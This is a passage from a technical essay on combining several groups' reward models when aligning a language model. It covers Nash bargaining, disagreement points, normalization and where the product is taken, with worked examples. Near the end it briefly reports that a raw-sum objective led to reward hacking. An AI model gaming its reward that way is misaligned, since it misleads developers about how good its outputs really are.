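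A floor is worse than a constant. If the code replaces any gain below ε with ε, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero or a negative number, a group below the floor has no influence. With a floor of 0.05 and group 2's rewards divided by 100, all three responses leave group 2 below the floor, so the policy does what group 1 wants. The floor also makes the objective non-concave, because the slope jumps from zero to 1/ε as a gain rises past ε.

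Clipping rewards at a fixed limit has a similar effect on high rewards. A cap of 15 changes nothing in the original example. But if group 2's rewards are first multiplied by 10, the cap sets its rewards for B and C both to 15, so they no longer show that the group prefers C.

Any other nonlinear transformation of the rewards raises the same problem, though some are much less sensitive than a plain sum. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues replace each reward with log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the reward of a reference response, and the subtraction removes the arbitrary shift. If the judgements are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards from several reward models is the log probability that the response beats its reference on all of them. In their example, one response beats the reference 90 percent of the time on each of two properties, and another beats it 45 percent of the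 time on the first and 99 percent on the second. Adding raw rewards treats the two responses as equally good. Adding transformed rewards makes the balanced response 1.8 times as likely as the other, if the two start out equally likely and the KL weight is 1.

When we double the second reward model's scale, the raw sum makes the lopsided response 11 times as likely as the balanced one. The transformed sum still favours the balanced response, but the factor changes from 1.8 to 2.0, so it is robust to this rescaling but not invariant.

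### Other ways to get rid of the units

A developer could also rescale the rewards and then add them up. For a single group, any rescaling convention will do. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a person's preferences by a list of weights and normalizes it to have either a sum of 1 or a length of 1, since both express the same preferences. The choice matters when the developer adds different people's rewards together. Someone who cares equally about two features has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 if the sum is set to 1 and 0.71 and 0.71 if the length is, while someone who cares about only one feature has a weight of 1 either way. Setting the length to 1 instead of the sum therefore makes the rewards of the person who cares about two features count 41 percent more, while the other person's count the same.

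*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) reports that researchers in computational social choice usually scale each person's utilities so that they add up to 1 across all items. That works for a short list of items, but a prompt has an astronomical number of possible responses.

Standardizing is more practical. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) subtract a preference group's running average from each reward and divide by the group's running standard deviation (plus a small constant). On a task of predicting a user's next film from four candidates, this raised accuracy from 63.79 percent with ordinary normalization to 65.77 percent. The result shows that the method helps learning, but because the model receives information about the user and adapts to that person, the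 result doesn't show that a sum of standardized rewards is a fair way to choose one policy for everybody.

*Relative utilitarianism* rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, then sums the scores across people. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) derive two versions from axioms. The first picks the worst and best from the options currently available, and the second picks them from all possible options, as Dhillon and Mertens did in 1999.

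They object that no rational planner could hold the preferences the Nash rule implies. Suppose one option gives everything to the first person and another gives everything to the second. The Nash rule ranks a coin flip strictly above either option, even though the flip can only produce one of them. This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, by which a mixture can't be better than both of its parts. Someone who values a fair chance in itself will still prefer the coin flip. Relative utilitarianism satisfies the axiom, but a minority can lose every time. If two groups want A, a third wants C and no compromise exists, the normalized sum is 2 for A and 1 for C, so the model always answers A. Under the Nash rule, with gains measured from each group's worst response, the model answers C a third of the time.

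Alamdari and colleagues avoid comparing rewards between groups. For each group, they score a policy by the share of all possible policies that the group likes less. One of their rules maximizes the lowest score any group gives, and another, a version of the Borda count, maximizes the sum of the scores. They prove that there is always a policy that every group prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of all policies.

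One experiment compared two rank-based rules with utilitarian and maximin policies for a simulated inspector who can monitor one of five warehouses at a time, with stakeholders whose rewards were on different scales. With five stakeholders who each cared about a different warehouse, the geometric mean of range-normalized values was 0.05 for the utilitarian policy, 0.22 for the maximin policy, and about 0.54 for both rank-based rules. With ten stakeholders who cared about random sets of warehouses, the differences were smaller: 0.57 for the utilitarian policy, 0.47 for maximin, and 0.65 and 0.68 for the rank-based rules. The five-stakeholder result shows that mismatched units can badly distort the sum and the minimum. The geometric mean was used only for evaluation, and no policy trained to maximize it was tested.

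All of these alternatives depend on responses that nobody would choose. Add a response E to the A/B/C example, perhaps an insult aimed at group 2, which values it at −30. Group 1 values it at 0. Both groups prefer B to E, yet the outcomes change:

| Rule | Original example | Group 2's rewards × 10 | Original example plus E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | A | C | A |
| Maximin | B 43%, C 57% | A 58%, B 42% | B 43%, C 57% |
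| Nash, disagreement point at zero | B | B | B |
| Sum of range-normalized rewards | B | B | A |
| Sum of standardized rewards | B | B | A |
| Highest lowest rank | A 3%, B 97% | A 3%, B 97% | A 35%, B 65% |
| Highest sum of ranks | B | B | A 45%, B 55% |

(The standard deviations assume that A, B and C are equally common among the sampled responses and that E, when present, makes up 1 percent of them.)

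E is so bad for group 2 that the differences between A, B and C look trivial by comparison, so group 2 loses its influence over the choice among them. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that relative utilitarianism has this sensitivity to dominated options and traces the observation to Kenneth Arrow in 1951. Peitler and Schlag's version for bargaining avoids the problem with E by leaving out any option that puts someone below the disagreement point, but each person's scale still depends on that person's best option.

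Nakada and Nakamura's result in the previous section explains the pattern. Among efficient, continuous rules, only those in the Nash family are scale invariant and use a fixed function of the gains, so scale-invariant alternatives must use information about the other options. Relying on this information is a serious weakness for language models. The worst possible response to a prompt is probably text that the reward model was never trained on, so its score for that response is unreliable. Ranks would barely distinguish trained models, because a random policy over text would almost always produce gibberish and nearly any trained model would rank close to the top for every group.

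E can also change which policy the Nash rule selects. If the disagreement point is the reference policy and that policy produces E 1 percent of the time, E lowers group 2's disagreement value. The best policy then answers A 7 percent of the time, whereas without E it would always answer B.

### The objection that stakes matter

The most important objection to scale invariance is that some people have more at stake than others. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example against pooled rewards that also applies to the Nash rule. Suppose 70 percent of users prefer the first of two options by 1 unit, and the other 30 percent prefer the second by M units. A pooled Bradley–Terry reward favours the first option however large M is. The Nash rule, with weights equal to group sizes and gains measured from each group's worse option, chooses the first option 70 percent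 of the time, whether M is 3 or 3,000. The sum of utilities favours the second option once M exceeds 2.33.

Peitler and Schlag borrow a starker case from the economist David Pearce. Under option x, four children would each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but a fifth child would die of an illness that option y would cure. If each child's gain is counted from the worse of the two options, the Nash rule chooses x with probability 80 percent. Adding the children's utilities, each normalized over the same two options, also favors x, by 4 to 1. Both rules choose y if they measure utility from each child's own death, because an extra toy adds almost nothing to being alive. So the Nash rule can take stakes into account, but only relative to the disagreement point.

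The usual reply is that comparison data hardly measure stakes. Aouad and colleagues treat consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences, which their model supports because it gives every user the same amount of noise, but they also mention that a consistent user may just have the most informed opinion. Large gaps in reward between two responses are also hard to estimate from comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, someone with a gap of 6 chooses the worse response about once in 400 comparisons, and someone with a gap of 10 about once in 22,000. Few groups will label enough pairs to tell these gaps apart, unless there are intermediate responses whose smaller gaps can be added up. Halpern and colleagues likewise treat sparse feedback as a limit on what a developer can learn about a population's preferences and welfare.

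This reply seems right to me as a matter of measurement when the rewards are fitted separately to each group's comparisons. In that case, the Nash rule loses little by ignoring their scale.

The objection is much stronger when the numbers have a common unit from an outside source, such as money or health outcomes. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) collects such data by asking people how much they would pay for one response over another, whereas earlier methods inferred the strength of preferences from reward models fitted to plain comparisons. This unit isn't perfect, because a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Still, a developer who has such data would discard much of the information in it by using the Nash rule with equal weights. Giving a larger weight w_m to a group with more at stake would restore some of that information, and would at least make the judgement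 explicit.

The reply also creates a problem for the Nash rule, which needs no exchange rate between groups but still averages each group's rewards over prompts, and so depends on the size of reward gaps within a group. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues argue that these gaps don't automatically correspond to utilities. By their figures, moving from a response that beats the reference 99 percent of the time to one that beats it 99.9 percent of the time adds 2.3 to the reward, the same as moving from 50 percent to 91 percent, although most people would presumably care far more about the second improvement. A few prompts on which a group's annotators nearly all agree can therefore dominate the group's gain, and rescaling the group's reward as a whole does not correct this.

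## The disagreement point: from where each group's gain is counted

Rescaling a group's reward leaves the Nash policy unchanged only if the group's disagreement value is rescaled in the same way, and the Nash rule doesn't determine that value. When two people negotiate, it is what each of them gets if the talks fail. Groups of users don't negotiate, so the developer has to choose a fallback for them.

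Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) met the same difficulty in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, which treats rival moral theories as parties to a bargain. They found no obvious fact about what would happen without agreement, and concluded that the task is simply to choose a disagreement point that makes the rule give satisfactory answers. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, designers usually leave the disagreement point implicit.

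The disagreement point excludes every policy under which some group gains nothing, and it helps set the inverse-gain weights 1/g_m. Raising group m's disagreement value shrinks its gain under any given policy, so a unit of its reward counts for more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that, in bargaining terms, a party that stands to gain little from agreement is in a stronger position.

### Starting from the reference policy

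The most common proposal is d_m = V_m(π_ref). A developer can estimate this by sampling responses from the reference policy and averaging group m's reward over them. The proposal assumes that the model before preference training fairly represents what each group would otherwise have.

Suppose the reference policy in the A/B/C example answers A half of the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Its value is 6.5 for group 1 and 1.25 for group 2. Always answering B, the Nash choice so far, gives group 1 only 6, so the rule now excludes it. If the policy answers A with probability q and B otherwise, the product of gains is

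(4q − 0.5)(0.75 − 2q)

which is largest at q = 1/4. The Nash policy answers A 25 percent of the time and B 75 percent, for values of 7 and 1.5.

Now suppose the reference policy answers A, B and C with probabilities of 10, 20 and 70 percent. The disagreement values are then 2.2 for group 1 and 2.5 for group 2, and B gives group 2 less than its disagreement value. If the model answers C with probability q and B otherwise, the product of the two groups' gains is (3.8 − 6q)(q − 0.5), which peaks at q = 0.567. Group 1 then gets 2.6 and group 2 gets 2.57. Group 1's value has fallen from 7 to 2.6, although neither group's preferences changed.

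*PAFO* (2026), which trains reward models for groups of users, also measures gains from a baseline model but uses a weaker condition: a new model is an improvement if no group loses and at least one gains. With the first reference policy, that condition and efficiency allow any policy that answers A between 12.5 and 37.5 percent of the time and B otherwise. The Nash rule selects the midpoint of that range, where each group gets half of the most it could gain.

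Sampling error in the disagreement values can matter a lot when gains are small. With the second reference policy, group 2 can get at most 2.63 without pushing group 1 below 2.2. If the developer overestimates group 2's disagreement value by 0.14, no policy will appear to help both groups. An estimate from 100 sampled responses has a standard error of about 0.09.

### Other candidates and what they presume

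In the 2024 version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues use the worst response as the baseline, which resembles the origin that Nakamura and Kaneko used. In the A/B/C example, this baseline is the point (0, 0) used so far, which leads to the choice of B.

This choice assumes that the worst response is relevant and that the reward model scores it correctly. If the insulting response E, which group 2 values at −30, is available, group 2's gain is 30 at A, 32 at B and 33 at C. These gains are so similar that the Nash policy always answers A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list a variant that uses each party's worst outcome among only the efficient ones. No efficient policy ever gives E, so the disagreement point returns to (0, 0) and the Nash policy returns to B. With two groups, the variant measures each group's gain from what it would get under the other's favourite policy, which a developer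 could find with two extra training runs.

Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objected that Nakamura and Kaneko's function lets a minute change for someone very badly off outweigh enormous changes for others. Raising one person's gain from 0.001 to 0.002 makes up for halving another's from 1,000 to 500. If gains are counted from the reference policy, the extreme weights go instead to the groups that gain least from training, which may be the groups that the reference policy already serves best.

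The disagreement point can also be a random policy. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* measures each person's welfare against a coin flip between the two responses on offer. If both responses come from the reference policy, the coin flip has the same average value as that policy. Picking uniformly from A, B and C would give (5.33, 1.67), and the Nash policy would again be B. But picking uniformly from all strings of text would mean counting gains from gibberish, which every group presumably rates far below any real answer. The calculation in the next part of this section shows the effect of such a low starting point.

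Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a *random dictator* as the disagreement point, where one party is drawn by lot and decides alone. With two equal groups, each group's favourite policy is chosen with probability one half. This puts the disagreement point at (5, 1.5) in the example, and the Nash policy is again B. Using this point assumes that each group has a claim to an equal chance of getting its way. They prove that when there are only two pure options and the parties count from their worst outcomes, the Nash solution gives the same result as the random dictator.

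Other proposals start from what each group could get on its own. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) discusses two nations that share one machine, and requires the shared policy to give each player at least its best alternative to a negotiated agreement. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021), where groups learn about uncertain options together, the disagreement point is roughly the best a group could do if the groups shared no information. For language models, the natural equivalent is a separate model trained for each group alone. This makes sense if separate models would be worse because each would have less data or money. If every group could have a model that suits it perfectly, the disagreement point in the example would be (10, 3), which no shared policy can beat.

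One method sets the disagreement point through an initial competition between the objectives. Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, divide a network's parameters into blocks and assign each block one loss to minimize. When the blocks reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, the losses at that point become the disagreement values for a cooperative second phase. In their main experiment, three small networks each handled one part of the domain of a fluid equation, and the method outperformed established optimizers for several objectives. They also tested it on an image-style generative network, but not on a language model.

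The equilibrium depends on which parameters each objective controls. The fluid equation suggests a division because each small network covers its own region, but there is no comparable way to assign a language model's parameters to groups of users. Competition may also reward groups for being able to harm others. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes a version of bargaining from Nash's 1953 paper in which each player chooses a threat, knowing that bargaining will start from the pair of threats. That starting point can be worse for a player than an ordinary Nash equilibrium. A developer acting as arbitrator has little reason to give a group better terms because it can spoil the model for others.

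The table applies these candidates to the A/B/C example, with no KL penalty. The third reference policy answers C 98 percent of the time, and A and B 1 percent each.

| Disagreement point | Its values | Nash policy | Group values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's worst response | (0, 0) | B | 6, 2 |
| Uniform choice from A, B, C | (5.33, 1.67) | B | 6, 2 |
| Random dictator | (5, 1.5) | B | 6, 2 |
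| Reference 50/25/25 | (6.5, 1.25) | A 25%, B 75% | 7, 1.5 |
| Reference 10/20/70 | (2.2, 2.5) | B 43%, C 57% | 2.6, 2.57 |
| Reference 1/1/98 | (0.16, 2.96) | B 3%, C 97% | 0.2, 2.97 |
| A separate perfect model for each group | (10, 3) | none | none |

The three disagreement points that treat the groups alike all lead to B, partly because B is a sharp corner of the set of possible values, so several sets of weights lead to it.

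### A constant in place of a baseline

Some work fixes the disagreement point at a number, usually zero, which has a clear meaning in certain settings. In *Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (2024), groups bargain over a single training update, and an update of zero leaves every group where it was. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) scores language-model agents in a board game by the product of their points per year, so zero means that a player earned nothing. Zero has no such clear meaning for a Bradley–Terry reward.

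In their revised paper, Zhong and colleagues replaced the worst-response baseline with a constant, C_0, which they add to every party's reward. All their guarantees hold for one fixed choice of C_0, and the A/B/C example shows how much that choice can matter.

In terms of gains, adding C_0 to both groups' rewards in the A/B/C example puts the disagreement point at (−C_0, −C_0). If the policy answers A with probability q and B otherwise, the product is

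(6 + C_0 + 4q)(2 + C_0 − 2q)

which is largest at q = (C_0 − 2)/8, as long as that number lies between 0 and 1. So B remains the best policy until C_0 exceeds 2. At C_0 = 5 the policy answers A 37.5 percent of the time, and from C_0 = 10 it always answers A, the utilitarian choice.

The product turns into a sum in general, and the proof only needs the fact that log(1 + t) lies between t − t²/2 and t when t is not negative. Suppose all group values lie between 0 and some maximum v. Then

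Σ_m log(C_0 + V_m) = M log C_0 + Σ_m log(1 + V_m/C_0)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. Multiplying the second by C_0 doesn't change which policy maximizes it, and the result lies between Σ_m V_m − M·v²/(2C_0) and Σ_m V_m. The policy with the largest product therefore has a total value within M·v²/(2C_0) of the best possible total, and this gap shrinks to zero as C_0 grows.

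The inverse-gain weights give the same result more directly. At the optimum they are 1/(C_0 + V_m), so they are nearly equal when C_0 is much larger than any V_m. If the objective includes a KL penalty, a large C_0 also strengthens that penalty relative to the rewards, because the objective is then approximately (1/C_0) · (Σ_m V_m − C_0·β·KL) plus a constant. With β = 0.1, a C_0 of 100 acts like a penalty weight of 10 on the plain sum of rewards and holds the model close to the reference policy.

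The revised paper requires C_0 to exceed BL, its upper limit on the rest of the reward. The rewards in the A/B/C example reach 10. If those are the rewards before the constant is added, BL must be at least 10, so C_0 would be above 10 and the Nash objective would always select the utilitarian response. Centring each group's rewards, so that its best and worst lie equally far from zero, would allow C_0 to fall to just above 5. Even then, A would beat B, because the paper considers only deterministic policies here and the products would be about 35 for A and 33 for B.

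The paper's example can't show this effect. Two parties value three alternatives at 1, 1/2 and 0, in opposite orders, so the compromise is worth 1/2 to each. With C_0 added to each party's value, the product of the two values is (C_0 + 1/2)² for the compromise and C_0(C_0 + 1) for either extreme. The compromise's product is larger by 1/4 whatever C_0 is.

The constant helps in the theory because it keeps every party's value above C_0 − BL, away from the point where a small error in an estimated reward causes a huge change in the logarithm. This is presumably why the paper uses it. But the constant also limits how much the objective can favour a badly served party. All values lie between C_0 − BL and C_0 + BL, so if C_0 is twice BL, no party's reward can count more than three times as much as another's. If C_0 is ten times BL, the limit is 1.22 times.

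A very poor baseline policy has a similar effect. If each group m's value is far above its disagreement value, by roughly L_m, and the policies under consideration differ only slightly by comparison, the same expansion gives a sum of group values with weights close to 1/L_m. This is still scale invariant, since L_m grows with the group's rewards, but it no longer protects a group that does badly among the good policies. Suppose the reference policy produces useless text 90 percent of the time and B otherwise. If both groups value that text at −20, the Nash policy always answers A. If group 2 instead values it at −6, the policy answers B. The balance between A and B therefore depends on how much each group dislikes text that no trained model will produce.

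### When no policy improves every group

For some disagreement points, no policy gives every group a positive gain. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) requires only that a bargaining problem have some outcome at least as good as the disagreement point for everyone. When the reference policy is the disagreement point, it always meets this condition, because it is as good as itself. But if no policy is strictly better for every group, the product of gains is zero for every policy that leaves no group worse off, and the objective ranks all of these policies equally.

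There is an exact test for gains counted from the reference policy. For each group and prompt, subtract the average reward of the reference policy's responses:

h_m(x, y) = r_m(x, y) − (average of r_m(x, y′) over responses y′ from π_ref)

The gain of group m under a policy π is then the average of its centred reward h_m over prompts and π's responses. If the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, as a language model does when it samples from its full distribution, then some policy improves every group unless a convex combination Σ_m λ_m h_m is zero for every prompt and response.

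If the combination is zero everywhere, the weighted gains add up to zero under any policy, so they can't all be positive. For the converse, suppose no policy improves every group. The possible lists of gains form a convex set that doesn't touch the region where all gains are positive, so a hyperplane separates the two. Its coefficients are weights λ_m for which Σ_m λ_m g_m is never above zero. With these weights, the combination of centred rewards can't be positive for any response, because a policy that gave that response more often would push the weighted sum of gains above zero. On each prompt the combination also averages to zero under the reference policy, which gives every response some probability, so it must be zero everywhere.

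Directly opposed rewards fail the test. If A and C were the only responses and the reference policy gave each half of the time, the centred rewards would be 5 and −5 for group 1 and −1.5 and 1.5 for group 2. Weights of 3/13 and 10/13 cancel them. Any two groups that rank two responses to a single prompt in opposite orders fail in the same way. Three groups can also fail, even if no two of them are directly opposed. Suppose each group values its own favourite response at 1 and the other two groups' favourites at −1/2. The rewards for each response add up to zero, so two groups can gain together only if the third loses.

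Another case is a group that the reference policy already serves perfectly. If the reference policy always answers C, group 2 has nothing to gain and loses from any change, so it has a veto. A model that gives every response some probability can serve a group perfectly only if that group is indifferent between all responses. Such a group fails the test by itself, with a weight of 1.

Exact cancellation should be rare with fitted rewards, because the same weights would have to produce it on every prompt. A KL budget doesn't make it more likely, because if some policy at a finite KL divergence makes every group better off, mixing a little of it into the reference policy does too, however small the budget. Near-cancellation is the more realistic problem. The reference policy with 98 percent C passes the test, but the Nash policy lowers C only to 97 percent. Training also begins at the reference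 policy, where every gain is zero.

A developer can get around these problems in several ways, each of which gives something up.

Lowering every disagreement value by a small slack makes the reference policy eligible, but each group may then lose up to that amount. The slack should be in each group's own units to preserve scale invariance. With the 98 percent reference policy, setting each group's slack to one standard deviation of its reward under that policy raises group 1's value from 0.2 to 0.56. It lowers group 2's value to 2.91, slightly below its 2.96 under the reference policy.

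Another fix is to remove the blocked groups from the product and require only that they not lose. The remaining groups' gains then determine the policy. Removing an indifferent group harms no one, but a perfectly served group can still veto any policy that would make it worse off. When rewards conflict as they do in the three-group example, the developer would also have to decide which groups to remove.

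Foglia and colleagues replace each gain g inside the logarithm with a smooth positive substitute, (1/κ) · log(1 + e^(κg)), plus a small constant ε. The substitute is close to g when g is well above zero, and the objective remains defined when g is negative, so the optimizer doesn't have to keep every gain positive at every step. However, the method no longer guarantees that every group gains, and κ and ε make the objective depend on the reward's units again. With ε = 0, a group's weight can never exceed κ, which they set to 5, so gains to other groups can outweigh one group's loss. With a positive ε, the weight approaches zero as the group falls further below its disagreement value. If ε were 10⁻⁸, the weight would fall to half its maximum when the group was about 3.4 reward units below that value.

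Finally, a developer can keep the guarantee without maximizing the product. *Algorithmic Impact* maximizes total welfare subject to a floor for each person. A floor at the value of random choice is always feasible, since random choice meets it. The solution maximizes a weighted sum, with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below their floors. In the A/B/C example, with the 50/25/25 reference policy as the floor, the model answers A 37.5 percent of the time and B otherwise. Group 1 gets a value of 7.5, which includes the entire improvement, and group 2 gets 1.25, exactly its floor. This rule also requires the groups' values to be in comparable units again.

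### Does the reference policy deserve protection?

The argument for counting gains from the reference policy is that preference training will then leave no group worse off on average, at least as measured by the group's fitted reward. *Algorithmic Impact* suggests what can happen under rules without this guarantee. It fitted linear preferences to the choices of 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model responses, then calculated each person's welfare under different rules. Maximizing total welfare, pooling all labels as ordinary RLHF does, and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than random choice would. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. A small number of people whose floors were binding accounted for the loss. These results are calculated from fitted preferences over pairs of responses, and no language model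 was trained, but they suggest that the usual rules normally harm some users.

The argument against using the reference policy as the disagreement point is that its values are an accident of its training data, and the Nash rule turns them into entitlements. Group 1's value in the example is 7, 2.6 or 0.2, depending only on how often the reference policy answers A, B and C. A group that the reference policy favours is protected twice, because it can't fall below its existing value and its small remaining gain gives it a large weight. At the optimum for the 98 percent reference policy, a unit of group 2's reward counts six times as much as a unit of group 1's, although group 2 already has nearly everything it wants.

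A developer could separate the two forms of protection by requiring that no group fall below its reference value, but counting the gains in the product from a point that treats the groups alike, such as (0, 0) in the example. With the 10/20/70 reference policy, the values become 3 and 2.5 instead of 2.6 and 2.57, so group 1 gets all of the improvement. But with the 98 percent reference policy, group 1's value rises only from 0.2 to 0.24. When the reference policy is that lopsided, the guarantee causes nearly all of the bias, so a developer can't keep the guarantee without the bias.

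The dispute is about whether a group that the reference policy serves well is entitled to keep what it has. Its claim is fairly strong if people already use the reference policy, because they may have come to rely on it and would notice the loss. The claim is much weaker if the reference policy is an intermediate checkpoint that nobody outside the company has used. In that case, a disagreement point that treats the groups alike seems easier to defend, even though some group may score lower than it would have under the checkpoint.

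Either way, someone has to make the choice. *Algorithmic Impact* acknowledges that setting floors and weights concentrates power in whoever sets them, and leaves open who that should be. It adds that in ordinary RLHF, the makeup of the labelling pool already determines people's weights. The data that shape a reference policy play the same role in the Nash objective. A developer who changes those data before preference training changes every group's disagreement value without changing the formula.

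## One response, one prompt or the whole policy: where the product is taken

The Nash objective used so far averages each group's reward over all prompts and responses, then multiplies the groups' gains. Several published objectives multiply first and average afterwards, which can produce a very different model.

Write E_x for the average over prompts, V_m(π, x) for group m's average reward on prompt x alone, and d_m(x) for its disagreement value on that prompt. A developer can then take the product at three levels:

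- For each response: E_x E_y [ Π_m (r_m(x, y) − d_m(x)) ], with y drawn from the policy
- For each prompt: E_x [ Π_m (V_m(π, x) − d_m(x)) ]
- For the whole policy: Π_m (V_m(π) − d_m)

The utilitarian rule has only one version, because summing the groups' utilities and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then summing. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) makes the same point about linear functions in general, and adds that nonlinear functions lead to significantly different policies depending on whether they are applied before or after averaging.

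In their March 2024 paper, Zhong and colleagues compute a product for each prompt and average the results. Because their policies are deterministic, the response-level and prompt-level formulas coincide. Their revised version, *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, averages each party's reward over prompts before multiplying, so its product is at the policy level. Bakker and colleagues worked at the response level, scoring one draft statement at a time. The closest match for the prompt level is *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, which is not about language models. It assigns options to agents by lottery and computes a separate Nash welfare for every round.

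### Two prompts, two groups

Suppose two prompts are equally common. Each has three possible responses, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to the two groups. The disagreement point is zero and there is no KL penalty.

The per-response products are 0, 0 and 16, so the first objective always picks (4, 4). The per-prompt objective does better by flipping a coin between the two lopsided responses, which gives each group an expected gain of 5 and a product of 25. (A deterministic policy can't flip coins, so the 2024 objective of Zhong and colleagues would also pick (4, 4).)

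A policy can score 25 under the whole-policy objective without randomizing. If it gives group 1's preferred response on the first prompt and group 2's on the second, the average gains are (5, 5). Flipping a coin between the two responses on both prompts gives the same score, so this objective ranks the two policies equally.

That tie breaks once the groups care about different prompts. Change the lopsided responses to (12, 0) and (0, 8) on the first prompt and to (8, 0) and (0, 12) on the second:

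| Where the product is taken | Original rewards | Average gains | Changed rewards | Average gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each response | (4, 4) on both prompts | 4, 4 | (4, 4) on both prompts | 4, 4 |
| Each prompt | coin flip on both prompts | 5, 5 | coin flip on both prompts | 5, 5 |
| Whole policy | each group wins one prompt, or coin flips | 5, 5 | group 1 wins the first, group 2 the second | 6, 6 |

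With the changed rewards, maximizing the whole-policy objective produces a trade that benefits both groups, much as Bill and Jack gained by swapping things they valued differently. Maximizing the per-prompt objective doesn't produce this trade because that objective doesn't account for how much a prompt matters to a group. Multiplying group 1's gains on one prompt by any positive factor leaves the best mixture for that prompt unchanged. This helps when the rewards are unreliable, because a few prompts with huge fitted gaps can't dominate a group's gain, as they can when the developer averages over prompts first.

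Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *AETDICE*, from reinforcement learning with several objectives. An even mixture of two lopsided actions has a product of 25 when computed from average returns, but 9 when computed from any single run. A balanced action has a product of 16 either way. The balanced action is therefore best if the logarithm is taken before averaging, and the mixture is best if it is taken after.

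### The user who sees one answer

The per-response objective avoids leaving a group with nothing on any answer whenever it can, even if the alternative gives every group very little. It would choose a compromise worth only (0.1, 0.1) over an answer that gives one group nothing, because the compromise has a product of 0.01 and the other answer has a product of zero. The guaranteed minimum of 1/M of each group's best possible gain doesn't hold at this level either. In the two-prompt example that minimum is 5, but the per-response policy gives each group 4.

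The literature on reinforcement learning with several objectives offers an argument for accepting lower average rewards. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) compares two policies, one of which earns 50 percent more on average on both objectives but has a combined score of zero in every episode. The survey argues that a patient who receives one course of treatment should care about the score of that episode. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) gives a more general rule that the utility function should be applied to each outcome if the user's utility comes from one execution of the policy, and to the average outcome if it comes from many.

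The argument applies only partly to groups. A patient has several objectives, while a language model's user belongs to one group and has one reward. If that reward is a utility in Nash's sense, inferred from choices between gambles, users from both groups would prefer an even chance of 10 to a certain 4. They would therefore reject the per-response policy before learning how the coin landed.

Learned rewards aren't utilities in that sense, though, and people may well be more cautious than someone maximizing expected reward. Suppose a user's real utility is the square root of the reward. An even chance of 10 is then worth 1.58 and a certain 4 is worth 2, so the compromise has the larger product at all three levels, 4 against 2.5. This suggests correcting the shape of the rewards first, then deciding where to take the product. The framework that Kim and colleagues propose allows both steps,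 since it applies one function to each outcome before averaging and another to the averages.

The per-response product is easier to justify when both groups read the same text. Bakker and colleagues were looking for a statement that a whole group might endorse, and a statement that half of its readers reject does not meet that goal, even if it was chosen by a coin flip.

Under the per-prompt objective, users have to accept a lottery in which two people may ask the same question and get opposite answers, although each had a fair chance beforehand. The whole-policy objective can be harder to accept. A member of group 1 who only asks the second prompt may get the (0, 10) response every time. That person benefits from the average gain of 5 only if they care about others in the group who ask the first prompt.

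The result also depends on whose prompts enter the average. If nearly everyone who asks the first prompt belongs to group 2, giving the response group 1 prefers counts as a gain for group 1, but few of its members will notice it. A developer could instead average each group's reward over the prompts that its own members ask. The trade in the example would then be worthwhile only if each group's members ask the prompt on which their group wins.

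In *TriAlign*, the model writes a separate, personalized response for each social group. The objective sums R_i + λ · log(R_i + ε) over groups inside the average. Each group's term depends only on its own responses, apart from a penalty when accuracy differs between groups. Since R_i + λ · log(R_i + ε) rises with R_i, the best conversation for a group is the same with or without the logarithm. The logarithm can still affect the trained model, because the groups share one network and training limits how far that network drifts from the data, but it doesn't resolve disagreements between groups over a shared answer.

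### The product inside the log-sigmoid sum

The sum of log-sigmoids from Wang and colleagues, described earlier as a way to combine rewards in different units, is the logarithm of a product taken separately for each response. They derive it without referring to bargaining.

They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want a model that samples from the original model's responses on the condition that they are good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each response should then be proportional to

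π_ref(y | x) · p(good | x, y)

The KL-penalized optimum for a reward u has e^(u(x, y)/β) in place of p(good | x, y). At β = 1 the two match if u is the logarithm of p(good), and other values of β raise p(good) to the power 1/β. With several reward models and independent judgements, p(good) is a product with one factor per model, and its logarithm is the sum described earlier:

Σ_m log σ(r_m(x, y) − r_m^ref(x))

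Wang and colleagues used this sum in 2024 to train a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless. They counted a response as a win if it beat the median response of the model before alignment on both qualities. The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, and also did better when they picked the best of up to 191 samples instead of training. They attribute its advantage when the model stayed close to its starting point to the product, which keeps a high score on one quality from making up for a low score on the other. When the model moved further away, the raw sum also suffered from reward hacking. In their test with helpfulness alone, neither centring the rewards nor applying the log-sigmoid helped by itself.

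The experiment combined rewards for different qualities of a response rather than the preferences of different groups of people. Wang and colleagues draw this distinction when they compare their goal with Bakker and colleagues' work on people who disagree. The results are therefore evidence that a model can be trained on a per-response product and that this product can balance two rewards, but not that it treats groups fairly.

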